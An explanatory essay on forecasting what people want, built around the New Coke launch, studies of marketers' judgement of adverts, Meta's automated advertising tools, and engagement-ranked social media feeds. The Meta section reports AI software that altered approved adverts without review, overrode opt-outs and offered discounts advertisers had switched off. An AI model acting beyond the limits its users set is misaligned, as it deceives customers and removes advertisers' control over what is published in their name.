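In the 1950s Coke outsold Pepsi two to one. By 1984 its lead had shrunk to 4.9%, and it trailed Pepsi in grocery stores, according to *Big Launches are Hard to Predict* (Kohavi, 2024), which summarizes Thomas Oliver's book on the case. Pepsi was advertising blind taste tests that it had won by 52 to 48. Coca-Cola already spent more on advertising than Pepsi and sold its drink in more places, so its head of market research suspected that the taste was the problem.

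The company developed a sweeter formula and tested its taste from 1981 to 1984 on more than 190,000 people in 25 American and Canadian cities, as Time's *Fiddling with the Real Thing* reported at the launch. The new flavour beat the old one by 55% to 45%, and by 61% to 39% when the same people knew what they were tasting. Kohavi puts its lead over Pepsi at six to eight points, while a trade source told Time that it was as much as 12 points (56% to 44%).

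With 190,000 tasters, the sampling error is about a tenth of a percentage point. Most of them had probably tasted earlier versions, because according to Kohavi the chemists didn't have the winning formula until September 1984. But the error would still be below half a point with only 19,000 tasters.

These tests concerned flavour, and accounts disagree about whether anyone asked drinkers if they would accept losing the old Coke. *Why Coca-Cola New Coke Flopped* repeats the usual story that the researchers never asked how people would feel if the new formula replaced the old one. That may be true of the taste tests, but other accounts describe research on the change itself. According to The Branding Journal's *New Coke*, the company showed mock adverts to 2,000 people in ten cities in 1982 and asked whether they would try a new Coke, switch to it or be upset. The answers suggested that between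 10% and 12% of Coke drinkers would be unhappy.

According to EBSCO's account, about 12% of those who favoured Coke said they would be distressed if it were not available. Some people at headquarters expected to lose half of this group, or 6% of Coke's drinkers, and executives thought Pepsi drinkers would make up the loss.

The focus groups were more worrying. Damn Interesting's *The American Gustation Crisis of 1985* reports that about 11% of participants were hostile, including some who had preferred the new flavour in blind tests. Their indignation put pressure on others in their groups, and the researchers corrected the results for this pressure.

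The company could have sold both drinks, but its executives feared that this would split Coke's sales and make Pepsi the best-selling soft drink. They also disliked having a flagship that didn't taste the best. That left them to choose between replacing the old formula and keeping it.

### The launch and the protest

Coca-Cola announced the change on April 23, 1985, and stopped making the old drink within days. At first the research seemed right. Sales were 8% higher than a year earlier, and the company's weekly telephone surveys of 900 consumers showed high approval, as Mother Jones' *New Coke Didn’t Fail. It Was Murdered* recounts.

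The mood had changed by June, when the company's hotline was receiving 1,500 calls a day, up from 400, according to Coca-Cola's own history, *New Coke*. Gay Mullins, a retiree in Seattle, started a protest group that claimed to have recruited 100,000 people. Bottlers complained that friends and relatives were shunning them, and by mid-June sales were levelling off. On July 11, 79 days after the launch, the company announced that the old formula would return as Coca-Cola Classic. Classic soon far outsold the new drink, whose market share fell to about 3%.

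The calls are poor evidence of how many people objected. An extra 1,100 calls a day for all 79 days would total about 87,000, in a country of about 240 million people, and some callers surely rang more than once. Mullins is also an odd representative of people who disliked the new taste. He couldn't tell the two drinks apart on national television, and he had hoped that Coca-Cola or Pepsi would buy him out.

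### Why the groups and the surveys differed

In 1992 the marketing scholar Robert Schindler argued that the focus groups had contained a warning about social influence. A minority objected strongly, and people who had not minded the change began to side with them. A similar shift then happened across the country. On this reading, the researchers had treated the effect they needed to measure as contamination and removed it. Managers gave more weight to the surveys than to the focus groups. OpenAI similarly launched a ChatGPT update in April 2025 despite some testers' doubts.

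A survey of individuals can easily miss such an effect, because people answer before they have discussed the change. The survey and the groups can both be accurate even when their results look different. If 11% of drinkers are hostile and each group has eight members chosen at random, 61% of groups will contain at least one hostile person, so a manager who watches ten groups will probably see objections in about six. The groups are the better guide only if people will argue about the product after the launch as they do in the groups.

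Deis turned this idea into a mathematical model. Supporters of a change start with an opinion of 1 and opponents with an opinion of 0, but the opponents hold their view more firmly. People meet in random pairs, and each moves to a weighted average of their own opinion and the other person's. A firm opinion has a larger weight, so it moves less. If 10% are opponents and their initial opinions have ten times the weight, average support falls from 0.90 to about 0.79 under Deis's equations.

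This drop appears in mixed groups but not in groups of like-minded people. Supporters who talk only to supporters stay at 1, and opponents who talk only to opponents stay at 0, so the weighted average remains 0.90. Following the usual advice to recruit similar people would therefore have made Coca-Cola's groups less informative.

Schindler's explanation also appears limited when tested in the model. A fall to 0.79 could hurt a brand with a narrow lead, but most of the support remains. Private conversation of this kind would not be enough to turn a popular drink into a national joke. The real protesters also had newspapers and television, which carried a few people's complaints to millions.

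Some direct evidence indicates that opinion of the brand changed while the taste remained popular. Coca-Cola's president, Donald Keough, reported overhearing a man at his country club say that he liked New Coke but would be damned if he'd "let Coca-Cola know that". Kohavi notes that after the launch, the new drink still beat Pepsi in blind tests, but Pepsi won overwhelmingly when tasters knew the brands. Before the launch, knowing the names had increased the new flavour's lead over old Coke. The two results aren't directly comparable because the rival drinks were different, but they suggest that the name had become a handicap.

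### Other explanations

Malcolm Gladwell popularised a different explanation in the book *Blink*. People in taste tests take only a sip or two, and a sweet drink that wins on the first sip may become sickly by the end of the can. This is a sound objection to sip tests, but Coca-Cola had also run a home trial that was closer to normal drinking. It sent two cases of a trial version, in regular Coke bottles, to each of 200 households that drank a lot of soft drinks, and told them only that it was "processed differently". The households overwhelmingly approved. According to Kohavi's summary, this trial came before the final formula, so it can't establish how much people would have liked that formula at home. But according to Mother Jones, surveys after the launch found that people who had finished their cans liked New Coke as much as the first-sip tests had suggested.

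Blind tests have another weakness. Raghubir, Tyebjee and Lin point out that what people see affects what they taste without their noticing, which makes it hard for managers to get valid answers. Coke drinkers may have been responding partly to the red can and the familiar lettering. That could explain why a better-tasting cola would win few customers from Pepsi. It explains the anger less well, because the new drink kept the name and, in many areas, the old packaging at first.

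Keough's explanation was that people had a deep emotional attachment to the original drink, which the research had failed to measure. On that view, drinkers were upset from the start, without others persuading them. The high approval in the first weeks counts against this explanation, since a widespread attachment should have shown up at once. But people may have felt the loss only when shops ran out of the old drink. Opinion would then have worsened gradually even if people hadn't influenced each other, so we can't infer from the timing how much of the hostility spread from person to person.

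The warning also looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. In 1984 Coca-Cola changed the sweetener in Tab, its older diet drink. Time reported that the company received thousands of angry letters, and that Tab's sales then stabilised. Managers who expected a noisy minority to calm down about New Coke had recently seen that happen with Tab.

### How much one launch can show

New Coke shows that a precise measurement can fail as a forecast when it covers less than the decision depends on. The taste tests measured which flavour people preferred, and later blind tests gave the same result. Testing many more people the same way would not have shown the company what would happen when it withdrew the old drink.

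The New Coke case can't show how well focus groups predict sales. To measure that, researchers would need a set of launches, including successful ones, with the groups' reactions recorded in advance. Suppose groups turn hostile before 80% of failures but also before 60% of successes. If half of all launches fail, a hostile group raises the chance of failure only from 50% to 57%. Nobody would write books about the successful products that focus groups had hated, so the famous cases would make focus groups seem much better at predicting failure than they were.

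Whether New Coke failed depends on what the company wanted from it. It plainly failed as a replacement for the old formula, but Coca-Cola now describes it as an attempt to revive the brand, and that result is harder to judge. Six months after the launch, Coke's sales had grown at twice the rate of Pepsi's, though later research attributes this to Cherry Coke, which appeared at about the same time.

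A test market where shops stopped selling the old drink would have better matched the decision the executives faced, because people would have experienced the loss and heard their neighbours complain about it. But it would also have revealed a plan the company was keeping secret from Pepsi, and a protest in one city might have reached the national news before the trial ended.

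## Choosing adverts: expert judgement and automated campaigns

Coca-Cola's managers relied on consumers' reactions to a drink, but companies often rely on a professional's judgement to choose an advert. For example, a brand manager may watch two finished commercials and decide which one to run.

In *Marketers' intuitions about the sales effectiveness of advertisements*, Hartnett, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) asked marketers around the world to predict which television adverts had sold more, and the marketers did no better than chance. *How's Your Judgement?* (Hartnett and Kennedy, 2017) gives the numbers. About 700 decision-makers at a global packaged-goods company and its agencies, including marketers, creative staff and consumer researchers, took an online survey. Each made up to five predictions, and 51% of the roughly 2,200 predictions were right.

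People who knew the product category did slightly better, as did those in marketing or consumer research roles. Hartnett and Kennedy put these advantages at 5% to 10%. Length of service made no difference, and neither did responsibility for approving adverts.

A poor measure of sales could make good judges look bad, but it would have to be wrong about which advert sold more in 47.5% of pairs to make someone who is really right 70% of the time appear right only 51% of the time. Such a measure would be little better than chance, and category experience would hardly have helped anyone predict its results.

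Under the earlier bell-curve assumptions, an approver whose opinions correlate with value at r picks the better of two random designs with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. At the earlier correlation of 0.5, that is two times in three. An accuracy of 51% implies a correlation of about 0.03, which reduces the gain from letting the approver choose among ten untouched designs from 0.77 standard deviations to 0.05.

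### Rating adverts against a checklist

One remedy is to judge an advert by many small questions instead of an overall impression. Armstrong, Du and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Validity of Evidence-Based Persuasion Principles*, used 195 principles that Armstrong had drawn from a century of research. Each principle has conditions. For example, an advert should present both sides of an argument only if it refutes the strong opposing points.

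The test used 96 pairs of American print adverts, each pair for the same product and brand. Seventeen people with no advertising background trained for about an hour, then rated how well the adverts followed the principles. Five raters judged each pair. The researchers combined the ratings, giving more weight to principles with more evidence, and predicted that the advert with the higher total would be more effective. The predictions were correct for 74.5% of pairs.

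For comparison, 144 people with some advertising experience made 2,764 unaided predictions and got 55.4% right, though they had expected to get 85% right. People without experience did almost as well, at 54.1%. The researchers also tried copy testing, the usual way to pretest an advert. Like a concept test, it relies on consumers' purchase intentions, and its predictions were right 57% of the time.

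The same formula converts these accuracies into the correlations in the table. The last column gives the gain from choosing the best of ten, in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Who or what chose | Outcome | Correct | Implied correlation | Gain from ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketers in Hartnett and colleagues | Sales | 51% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Experienced people, one at a time | Recall | 55.4% | 0.17 | 0.26 |
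| Copy testing | Recall | 57% | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| One rater with the principles | Recall | 61% | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Majority of experienced people | Recall | 63.9% | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Five raters with the principles | Recall | 74.5% | 0.70 | 1.07 |

The main reason for caution is the outcome measure. Armstrong and colleagues had no sales figures, so they used the share of people who could accurately describe an advert the day after seeing it. The Marketing Society's *The dangers of common sense* reports that how much an advert stands out, which researchers usually measure by awareness of it, is only weakly related to its effectiveness. In the data behind that article, how much people liked an advert mattered most. The article also cites industry research from the early 1990s in which pretests based on liking predicted sales better than other pretests did.

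Armstrong and colleagues argue that recall is a noisy measure of persuasion, so their test probably understates how well the principles work. But the principles may partly describe what makes an advert memorable, and would then be worse at predicting sales. The test also used few pairs, which gives the 74.5% a sampling error of about 4.5 percentage points, and it covered only practical products that buyers think hard about. Armstrong had earlier checked individual principles against adverts from the same series of books, though this led to the removal of only one minor principle.

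Only 16 of the 144 "experts" worked in advertising roles at agencies or at Microsoft, and they got 59.7% right. The other 128 were online workers who claimed at least a year's experience.

Even so, two of the improvements don't depend on accepting all 195 principles. The first was taking the majority view of independent judges, which raised the experienced group's score from 55.4% to 63.9%. According to Armstrong and colleagues, agencies usually judge adverts in meetings, where members can sway one another as they do in focus groups. The second was that the checklist forced people to look for longer. Unaided judges spent about a minute on each pair of adverts, while each rater with the checklist spent about 45 minutes. Five raters would therefore need almost two hours of combined work per advert, or about nine person-years for 10,000 adverts. Such careful human review suits a choice between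 two expensive commercials much better than it suits the output of a loop.

### Brain scans and software experiments

In 2012 the psychologist Emily Falk and two colleagues compared people's opinions and brain activity as predictors of how well adverts would work. About 30 smokers watched adverts from three television campaigns for an American telephone line that helps people quit. The smokers judged which campaigns would work best, and a scanner recorded activity in a region near the front of the brain that earlier research had linked to changes in behaviour. The researchers then measured how much calls to the line rose in the month after each campaign began. Ranking the campaigns by brain activity gave the same order as ranking them by the rise in calls, but the smokers' opinions gave a different order.

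Three campaigns can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would be right one time in six. Scanning more smokers would not change these odds, because they depend on the number of campaigns. The study gives a reason to doubt that people know which messages will influence them, but it is weak evidence that brain scans can identify those messages.

Software companies have a much larger record of expert predictions in their A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare how the groups behave. Teams usually test a change because they expect it to help. Ron Kohavi, who led this work at Microsoft, and his colleagues reported that only about a third of the tested ideas improved the measure they targeted. Another third made no clear difference, and the rest made it worse. Kohavi and colleagues later gave success rates of about 15% for Microsoft's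 search engine Bing and 8% for search at Airbnb.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the marketers' 51%. A marketer choosing between two adverts would be right half the time by guessing, but a random change to a well-tuned search engine would nearly always do nothing or cause harm. The engineers may therefore be skilled and still be wrong most of the time. Even so, their approval is poor evidence that a change works, and testing it is affordable.

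Test results can also be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas work, and testing detects 80% of them. If 2.5% of the other 900 also appear to succeed, the tests produce 80 true winners and about 22 false ones. More than a fifth of the apparent winners are then useless, so a team should repeat a test that gives a surprising result before building on it.

### Why approvers rarely find out

A search engine can record millions of clicks in a day, so a team soon learns whether its favourite idea failed. Learning whether an advert was profitable is much harder. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the adverts. An informative estimate of the return typically required more than ten million person-weeks of data, where one person-week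 is one person's purchases over one week.

Their worked example shows why. A typical two-week campaign costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the campaign must raise sales by 35 cents per person. But people spend $7 on average over those two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75, because most buy nothing and a few buy a lot.

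If N people see the adverts and N others don't, the standard error of the difference in average sales is $75 × √(2/N). With a million people in each group, that is 10.6 cents. An effect of 35 cents is 3.3 times as large, so the retailer can be fairly sure that the campaign affected sales.

It is harder to know whether the campaign made money. It breaks even at 28 cents per person, only 7 cents below the successful result. To separate those two figures as clearly, the retailer would need 25 times as many people, or 50 million (100 million person-weeks). An advert that earns 25% and one that breaks even differ by the same 7 cents, so a manager who picked the worse one would normally never know.

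Comparing people who saw an advert with people who didn't is not a reliable way to measure its effect, because advertisers target likely buyers. In another of Lewis and Rao's examples, an advert pays for itself if one viewer in 6,000 buys because of it. If the people it targets were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than other people, that difference is 600 times the advert's effect. Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, whose sales can respond more visibly.

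Hartnett and Kennedy recommend that marketers write down their predictions and check them. This would help, but slowly. If an approver is right 60% of the time, a company needs about 190 choices with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of showing that the approver does better than 50%. Collecting that many would take about 16 years at one choice a month.

### What Meta has automated

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wants to let software make and choose the adverts. In a May 2025 interview recounted by the trade publication PPC Land (2026), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said a business would state its objective and connect its bank account, and would need no creative work, targeting or measurement of its own. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Meta aimed to do this by the end of 2026. Under the plan, as summarized in Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad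 creation with AI by 2026*, an advertiser would supply a product image or web address and a budget, and Meta's software would create and target the whole campaign.

Much of this was available as separate tools by late 2026. Meta's Advantage+ tools handle targeting, placement, budgets and the choice between versions of an advert. They became the default for sales, lead and app campaigns in 2025, according to PPC Land. That autumn Meta also made Dynamic Media the default for catalogue adverts. It shows each viewer the product image or video that it predicts will engage them most. In June 2026 the company announced an "end-to-end" suite that needs only context and guidance from the advertiser, as Hale (2026) reports in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*. Meta has since opened Ads Manager, the site where advertisers run their campaigns, to other companies'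 AI agents, and Meta (2026) promotes the agents' ability to make changes there.

In October, Meta said that its own assistant would be able to generate parts of adverts, update targeting and change budgets (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*). But in November, Meta's new image model, Muse Image, was not yet available in the Advantage+ creative tools (Rijo, 2026, *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked*).

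Advertisers typically upload an image or video, set an objective and a budget, and can inspect a list of AI features. Meta's software can then crop the image, rewrite the text, animate a photo or generate a new picture, and it selects which version each person sees. PPC Land reports that the software can do this without notifying advertisers or requiring their approval of the altered version. Advertisers can ban specific words from generated text, but PPC Land found no documented way to lock part of an image. Since July 2025 they have been able to compare the performance of AI versions and originals, but only after the adverts have run.

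Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* says that Meta itself checks adverts, using automated and, in some instances, manual review. This review enforces Meta's policies, but it doesn't establish whether the retailer sells the bicycle in the picture.

Many of the features are switched on by default. Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing says in Gray's *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (2026) that Meta applies them unless the agency opts out, and sometimes adds them later to adverts built before the features existed. The agency Formada Social found that duplicating approved adverts switched the features back on, according to Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026). In such cases the approver has approved the original advert and, knowingly or not, a set of permissions to alter it, so customers see a version that the approver never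 reviewed.

### Adverts that ran unseen

The clothing brand Snag learned in early 2026 that its adverts had been altered when customers complained about strange pictures, including one of a woman with three legs. Other pictures made larger models thinner or replaced Black models with white women. Snag's chief executive, Brie Read, said Meta was altering 5% of the brand's adverts even though Snag had opted out of every AI feature it could find (Parisi, 2026, *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers*).

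Customers can easily notice an altered advert before the company does. If 5% of an advert's appearances are altered, an employee who sees it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only the original. But if the advert appears 100,000 times, 5,000 of those appearances are altered.

In June the outdoor retailer REI ran an Instagram advert showing a bicycle with a second pair of handlebars growing out of its saddle. The bicycle's maker had supplied a real photograph. REI said Meta had "auto-enrolled" the retailer in a personalization tool, which then altered the picture. The advert stayed up for about a week, until people on social media had mocked it widely. According to The Interline, it is very likely that nobody at REI or the bicycle maker saw the altered version before it ran, since Meta's system produced it on the fly.

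Similar reports continued into the autumn. After an account update opted the bookseller Bookshop.org into an AI feature, it found an illustration in one of its adverts that nobody there had made. Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* that the agency Exverus pulled live adverts to remove AI changes. In November, Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts*, described reports that the tools had offered customers discounts even when the advertiser had turned promotions off.

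Meta says advertisers remain in control. Its spokesperson Simone Levien told Marketing Brew that the company tests AI versions of adverts on a small share of appearances to improve results, and that advertisers can opt out in their account settings at any time. Levien wouldn't comment on the record about particular cases. The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*, citing a Business Insider investigation, reports that another spokesperson pointed to Meta's terms, which require advertisers to review what the AI produces. Meta also says millions of advertisers find the tools valuable.

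The opt-out works for some advertisers. Snag asked Meta to turn off AI testing on its account, and Meta did. But several agencies told Business Insider about a bug that switched AI settings back on. A duty to review adverts is also hard to meet when the software creates a new version after the review.

Nobody outside Meta knows how often these failures happen. According to PPC Land, nearly two million advertisers use Meta's generative features, and the known cases came to light because they were absurd or offensive. Business Insider interviewed eight advertisers and agency executives, who all said that cleaning up after the tools had become routine, but reporters looking into a problem tend to find people who have it. An executive at Iced Media, an official Meta partner agency, told Parisi in February that she had seen no other adverts go out without the advertiser's consent.

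According to Rijo, the trade magazine Adweek read new terms that Meta had planned for October 30 as making advertisers "solely responsible" for what Meta's AI does to their adverts, including through features that Meta itself switches on. Regulators asked for details, and Meta postponed the terms indefinitely, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely*. Even without the new terms, advertisers have to cover Meta's losses if a third party sues, and Meta caps its own liability at the fees an advertiser paid over the previous year, or $100 if that is more.

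### What an approver can still add

None of these complaints shows that the altered adverts sold less. A marketer who rejects an AI version because they think it won't sell is making the kind of prediction that marketers in Hartnett and colleagues' study got right 51% of the time. An experiment would be a better way to judge sales, provided that it measures the sales the adverts cause. Meta's own figures may not do that. PPC Land cites a study in which Advantage+ caused only 17% of the conversions (purchases or other desired actions) that Meta's system credited to it. That is one study, but Lewis and Rao's example of targeting likely buyers shows how such a gap can arise.

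An approver can check whether an advert is true and legal without forecasting how it will perform. Anyone who sells bicycles can see that a bicycle in an advert has too many handlebars, and a shop knows whether it is offering a discount. A false offer of 30% off will probably attract more clicks and sales than an honest advert, so a system that learns from those results would show it to more people. A final veto is worth having when, as in these cases, the approver knows something that the loop's score leaves out.

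Fit with the brand lies in between. A company is entitled to refuse to use AI pictures or to make its models thinner, however well such adverts sell, but it may misjudge how customers will react. Parisi cites an industry report in which 82% of advertising executives thought that Generation Z (people born from about 1997 onwards) felt positive about AI adverts, while only 45% of that generation did.

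The number of versions limits even the easy checks. A campaign with 50 adverts and 20 versions of each would take almost 17 hours to review at a minute per version. The advertiser could reduce that work by approving what the software may change, such as the background and the crop, but never the product, the price or a person's body. Software could compare prices with the shop's catalogue, and a person could look at the versions that change anything else. This would only work if the settings stayed as the advertiser left them and Meta held back each new version until someone had seen it.

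## Social media feeds: what users choose and what they say they want

What people buy shows whether a concept test or a marketer's choice of advert was right. Social media platforms judge every post by behaviour too. Their software predicts what each user will click, like or watch, puts the posts with the best predictions at the top of the feed, and uses the response to improve the next prediction. But many users say they regret the time they spend on these platforms, and if they mean it, behaviour may be the wrong standard.

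### Inferring wants from behaviour

Ranking by predicted engagement relies on revealed preference. If someone watches one video when they could have watched another, the platform infers that they wanted the first one more. This has advantages over asking, because users have to give up at least some time to act on a preference but not to claim one, and because behaviour covers every user and every post. Engagement ranking also works commercially. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and reports strong evidence that engagement ranking keeps people coming back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10%, respectively, over the next three months.

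Inferring what users want from what they choose requires several assumptions, which hold better for supermarket purchases than for scrolling through a feed. Users must know the alternatives and choose deliberately. Their preferences must be consistent, so that they want the same thing when scrolling at midnight as when getting up at six. The layout of the options must not determine what they choose.

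Default settings show how badly the assumption that choices reveal preferences can fail. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people chose to hide the like counts on posts when they had to switch hiding on. When hiding was the default, 35% left it on. The two figures can't both be the share of people who prefer hidden counts.

### A user with two selves

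Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop the assumption that users' preferences are consistent. They compare a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

In the model, a user looks at one item after another. The user's reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. The user also has an impulsive self, which reacts faster. With probability p, an item triggers the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item whatever the reflective self wants. But the reflective self decides whether to open the app, and it takes these lapses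 into account.

A visit therefore has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user would like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. Adding the phases gives:

Items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

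If the net value would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero.

Suppose v is 1.3, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The table shows what happens when the platform changes the feed.

| Feed | p | q | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 2.0 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.9 | 13 | 0 |
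| Slightly harder again | 0.76 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.923 | 13 | 3.9 |

Two of these changes lengthen the average visit from 10 items to 13. One raises the user's net value by 30% and the other reduces it to zero, but both would do equally well in an A/B test that measures only visit length. If the platform keeps making the feed harder to put down, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits.

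Content that hooks the impulsive self is not always bad for users, because gripping items can also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.4 × p, the user is best off when p is 0.5, with 11 items per visit and a net value of 4. A platform that maximizes the length of visits would raise p to about 0.87, where visits last 16.5 items and the net value is zero. Total value rose and then fell in the same way in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender. The platform in this model wants its users to be well off but misreads their behaviour.

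The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, which defenders of revealed preference would dispute. Someone who claims to want foreign news but spends the evening on cooking videos may simply enjoy cooking videos. The model also assumes that users foresee their lapses, so on average they never do worse by using a platform than by staying away, but some real users apparently do. In a randomized experiment by Allcott (2019), people who deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections reported higher wellbeing. Afterwards they used Facebook less and valued it less, which suggests that they had misjudged its value to them. But they had also learned less about the news during the break.

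### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter's ranking showed 806 American users with what those users said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

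Participants rated the anger in the engagement feed's tweets 0.47 standard deviations higher than in the chronological feed's, and their own anger after reading them 0.27 higher. For political tweets, the differences were 0.75 and 0.37. The engagement feed also contained 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards people's political opponents, and it left readers feeling worse about those opponents. It made readers both happier and angrier, although Milli and colleagues had expected a feed built to bring people back to make them happier and less angry.

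Even so, people wanted the tweets in the engagement feed slightly more than those in the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted the engagement feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. So engagement was a tolerable guide to stated preferences overall but a bad one for political tweets, where the ranking also had its largest effect on anger.

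The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 collected. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, more happiness and less political hostility. But almost all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed, and there were fewer tweets from that side. Readers' feelings about their opponents did not differ significantly between the two feeds. In a variant, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side.

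Participants never used this third feed, so the audit can't show whether they would have stayed on it or felt better after a month. They also rated their emotions and their wishes in the same sitting. People will usually say "no" to a tweet that annoys them, so a calmer feed is an almost automatic result. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the engagement ranking had selected about half of the tweets in the pool. A platform choosing from thousands of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

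### Experiments on live feeds

Learning how stated preferences affect use requires changing the feeds people actually see, which Meta has done on a large scale. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests and trains a model to predict everyone else's answers. When its earlier rules identified a match, they were right less than half the time. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, adding the new predictions to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, cut low ones by 6.8% and raised total engagement by 5.2%.

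Here the two kinds of preference moved together, which is good evidence that they need not conflict. But users were asked only whether a video matched their interests, just after watching it, and Meta reports no measure of wellbeing. A person can truthfully say that a video matched their interests and still regret staying up to watch it.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another team at Meta, compared three survey questions in *Retentive Relevance*. They asked some users whether a video matched their interests, some whether it was worth their time, and others how likely they were to return for more posts like it. They then added the answers to a model that predicted whether people would come back the next day. Answers about returning raised the model's accuracy from 78% to 83%, while answers to the other two questions made no significant difference. When Meta used predicted answers about returning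 in its ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%.

If a company keeps the survey question that best matches people's behaviour, its surveys will predict use better but be less useful as a check on it, because they will show little about where people's answers and behaviour differ. As in the earlier selection arithmetic, a second opinion adds least when it has the same errors as the score.

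Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested feeds based on researchers' ideas of what would help public debate, rather than on what users clicked or said they wanted. For six months around the 2024 American election, a browser extension gave 9,386 participants either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit. One alternative added news from credible outlets, and another promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties. Compared with the normal ranking, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

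Users reported a slightly worse experience, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly in the groups that saw added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Their wellbeing did not measurably change. A feed can therefore be better for public debate, neutral for wellbeing and a little less pleasant to use, and whoever approves it has to weigh these effects against each other in a single decision.

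Other attempts to improve feeds have gone wrong in ways that were hard to foresee. In one six-week field experiment, filtering toxic posts from Facebook, X and Reddit made people lonelier and increased their symptoms of anxiety and depression. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviewed users about what they wanted to see. The users added new preferences during the interviews and approved the resulting descriptions, but they did not prefer the feeds built from those descriptions. Some complained that the feed emphasized the wrong things. The descriptions accurately listed what users cared about but not how much each thing mattered, which made them poor instructions for building a feed.

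Effects on wellbeing are hard to detect in any of this work. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. A smaller experiment that finds no significant effect could therefore have missed a small benefit or harm, which could still matter across a billion users.

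### Idealized answers and shaped choices

When people say what they want from a feed, their answers can describe the person they would like to be. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers asked them to put together a feed for an invented person, partly to reduce the pressure to look good. Participants produced feeds of higher quality than one built to maximize engagement, and rated them more satisfying. But people may choose more wholesome reading for somebody else than they would enjoy themselves. The researchers also left out four people who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

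People also give up nothing by answering, which is one source of the hypothetical bias in pricing studies, and they often answer without much thought. Staff at several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users rarely pick anything below four on a five-point scale. Answers also depend on wording, so people respond differently to "Does this post make you angry?" than to a question about whether it would make other people angry. An instant rating, such as a thumbs-up for a chatbot's reply, may be as impulsive as a click.

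Platforms can't ask users about every post, so they have to predict most of the answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between its predictions and the real answers. Using such predictions to choose the best of ten posts gains only about 0.3 standard deviations of stated preference, even if the answers are perfect.

Users' decisions about which accounts to follow partly reflect what an algorithm showed them earlier. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid nearly 5,000 American users to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and led some to follow conservative activists. Users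 kept following such accounts after the algorithm was switched off. Because followed accounts determine what appears in a chronological feed, this also complicates the Twitter audit, which used that feed as its baseline. In the 2023 experiment, switching feeds in either direction had no significant effect on wellbeing.

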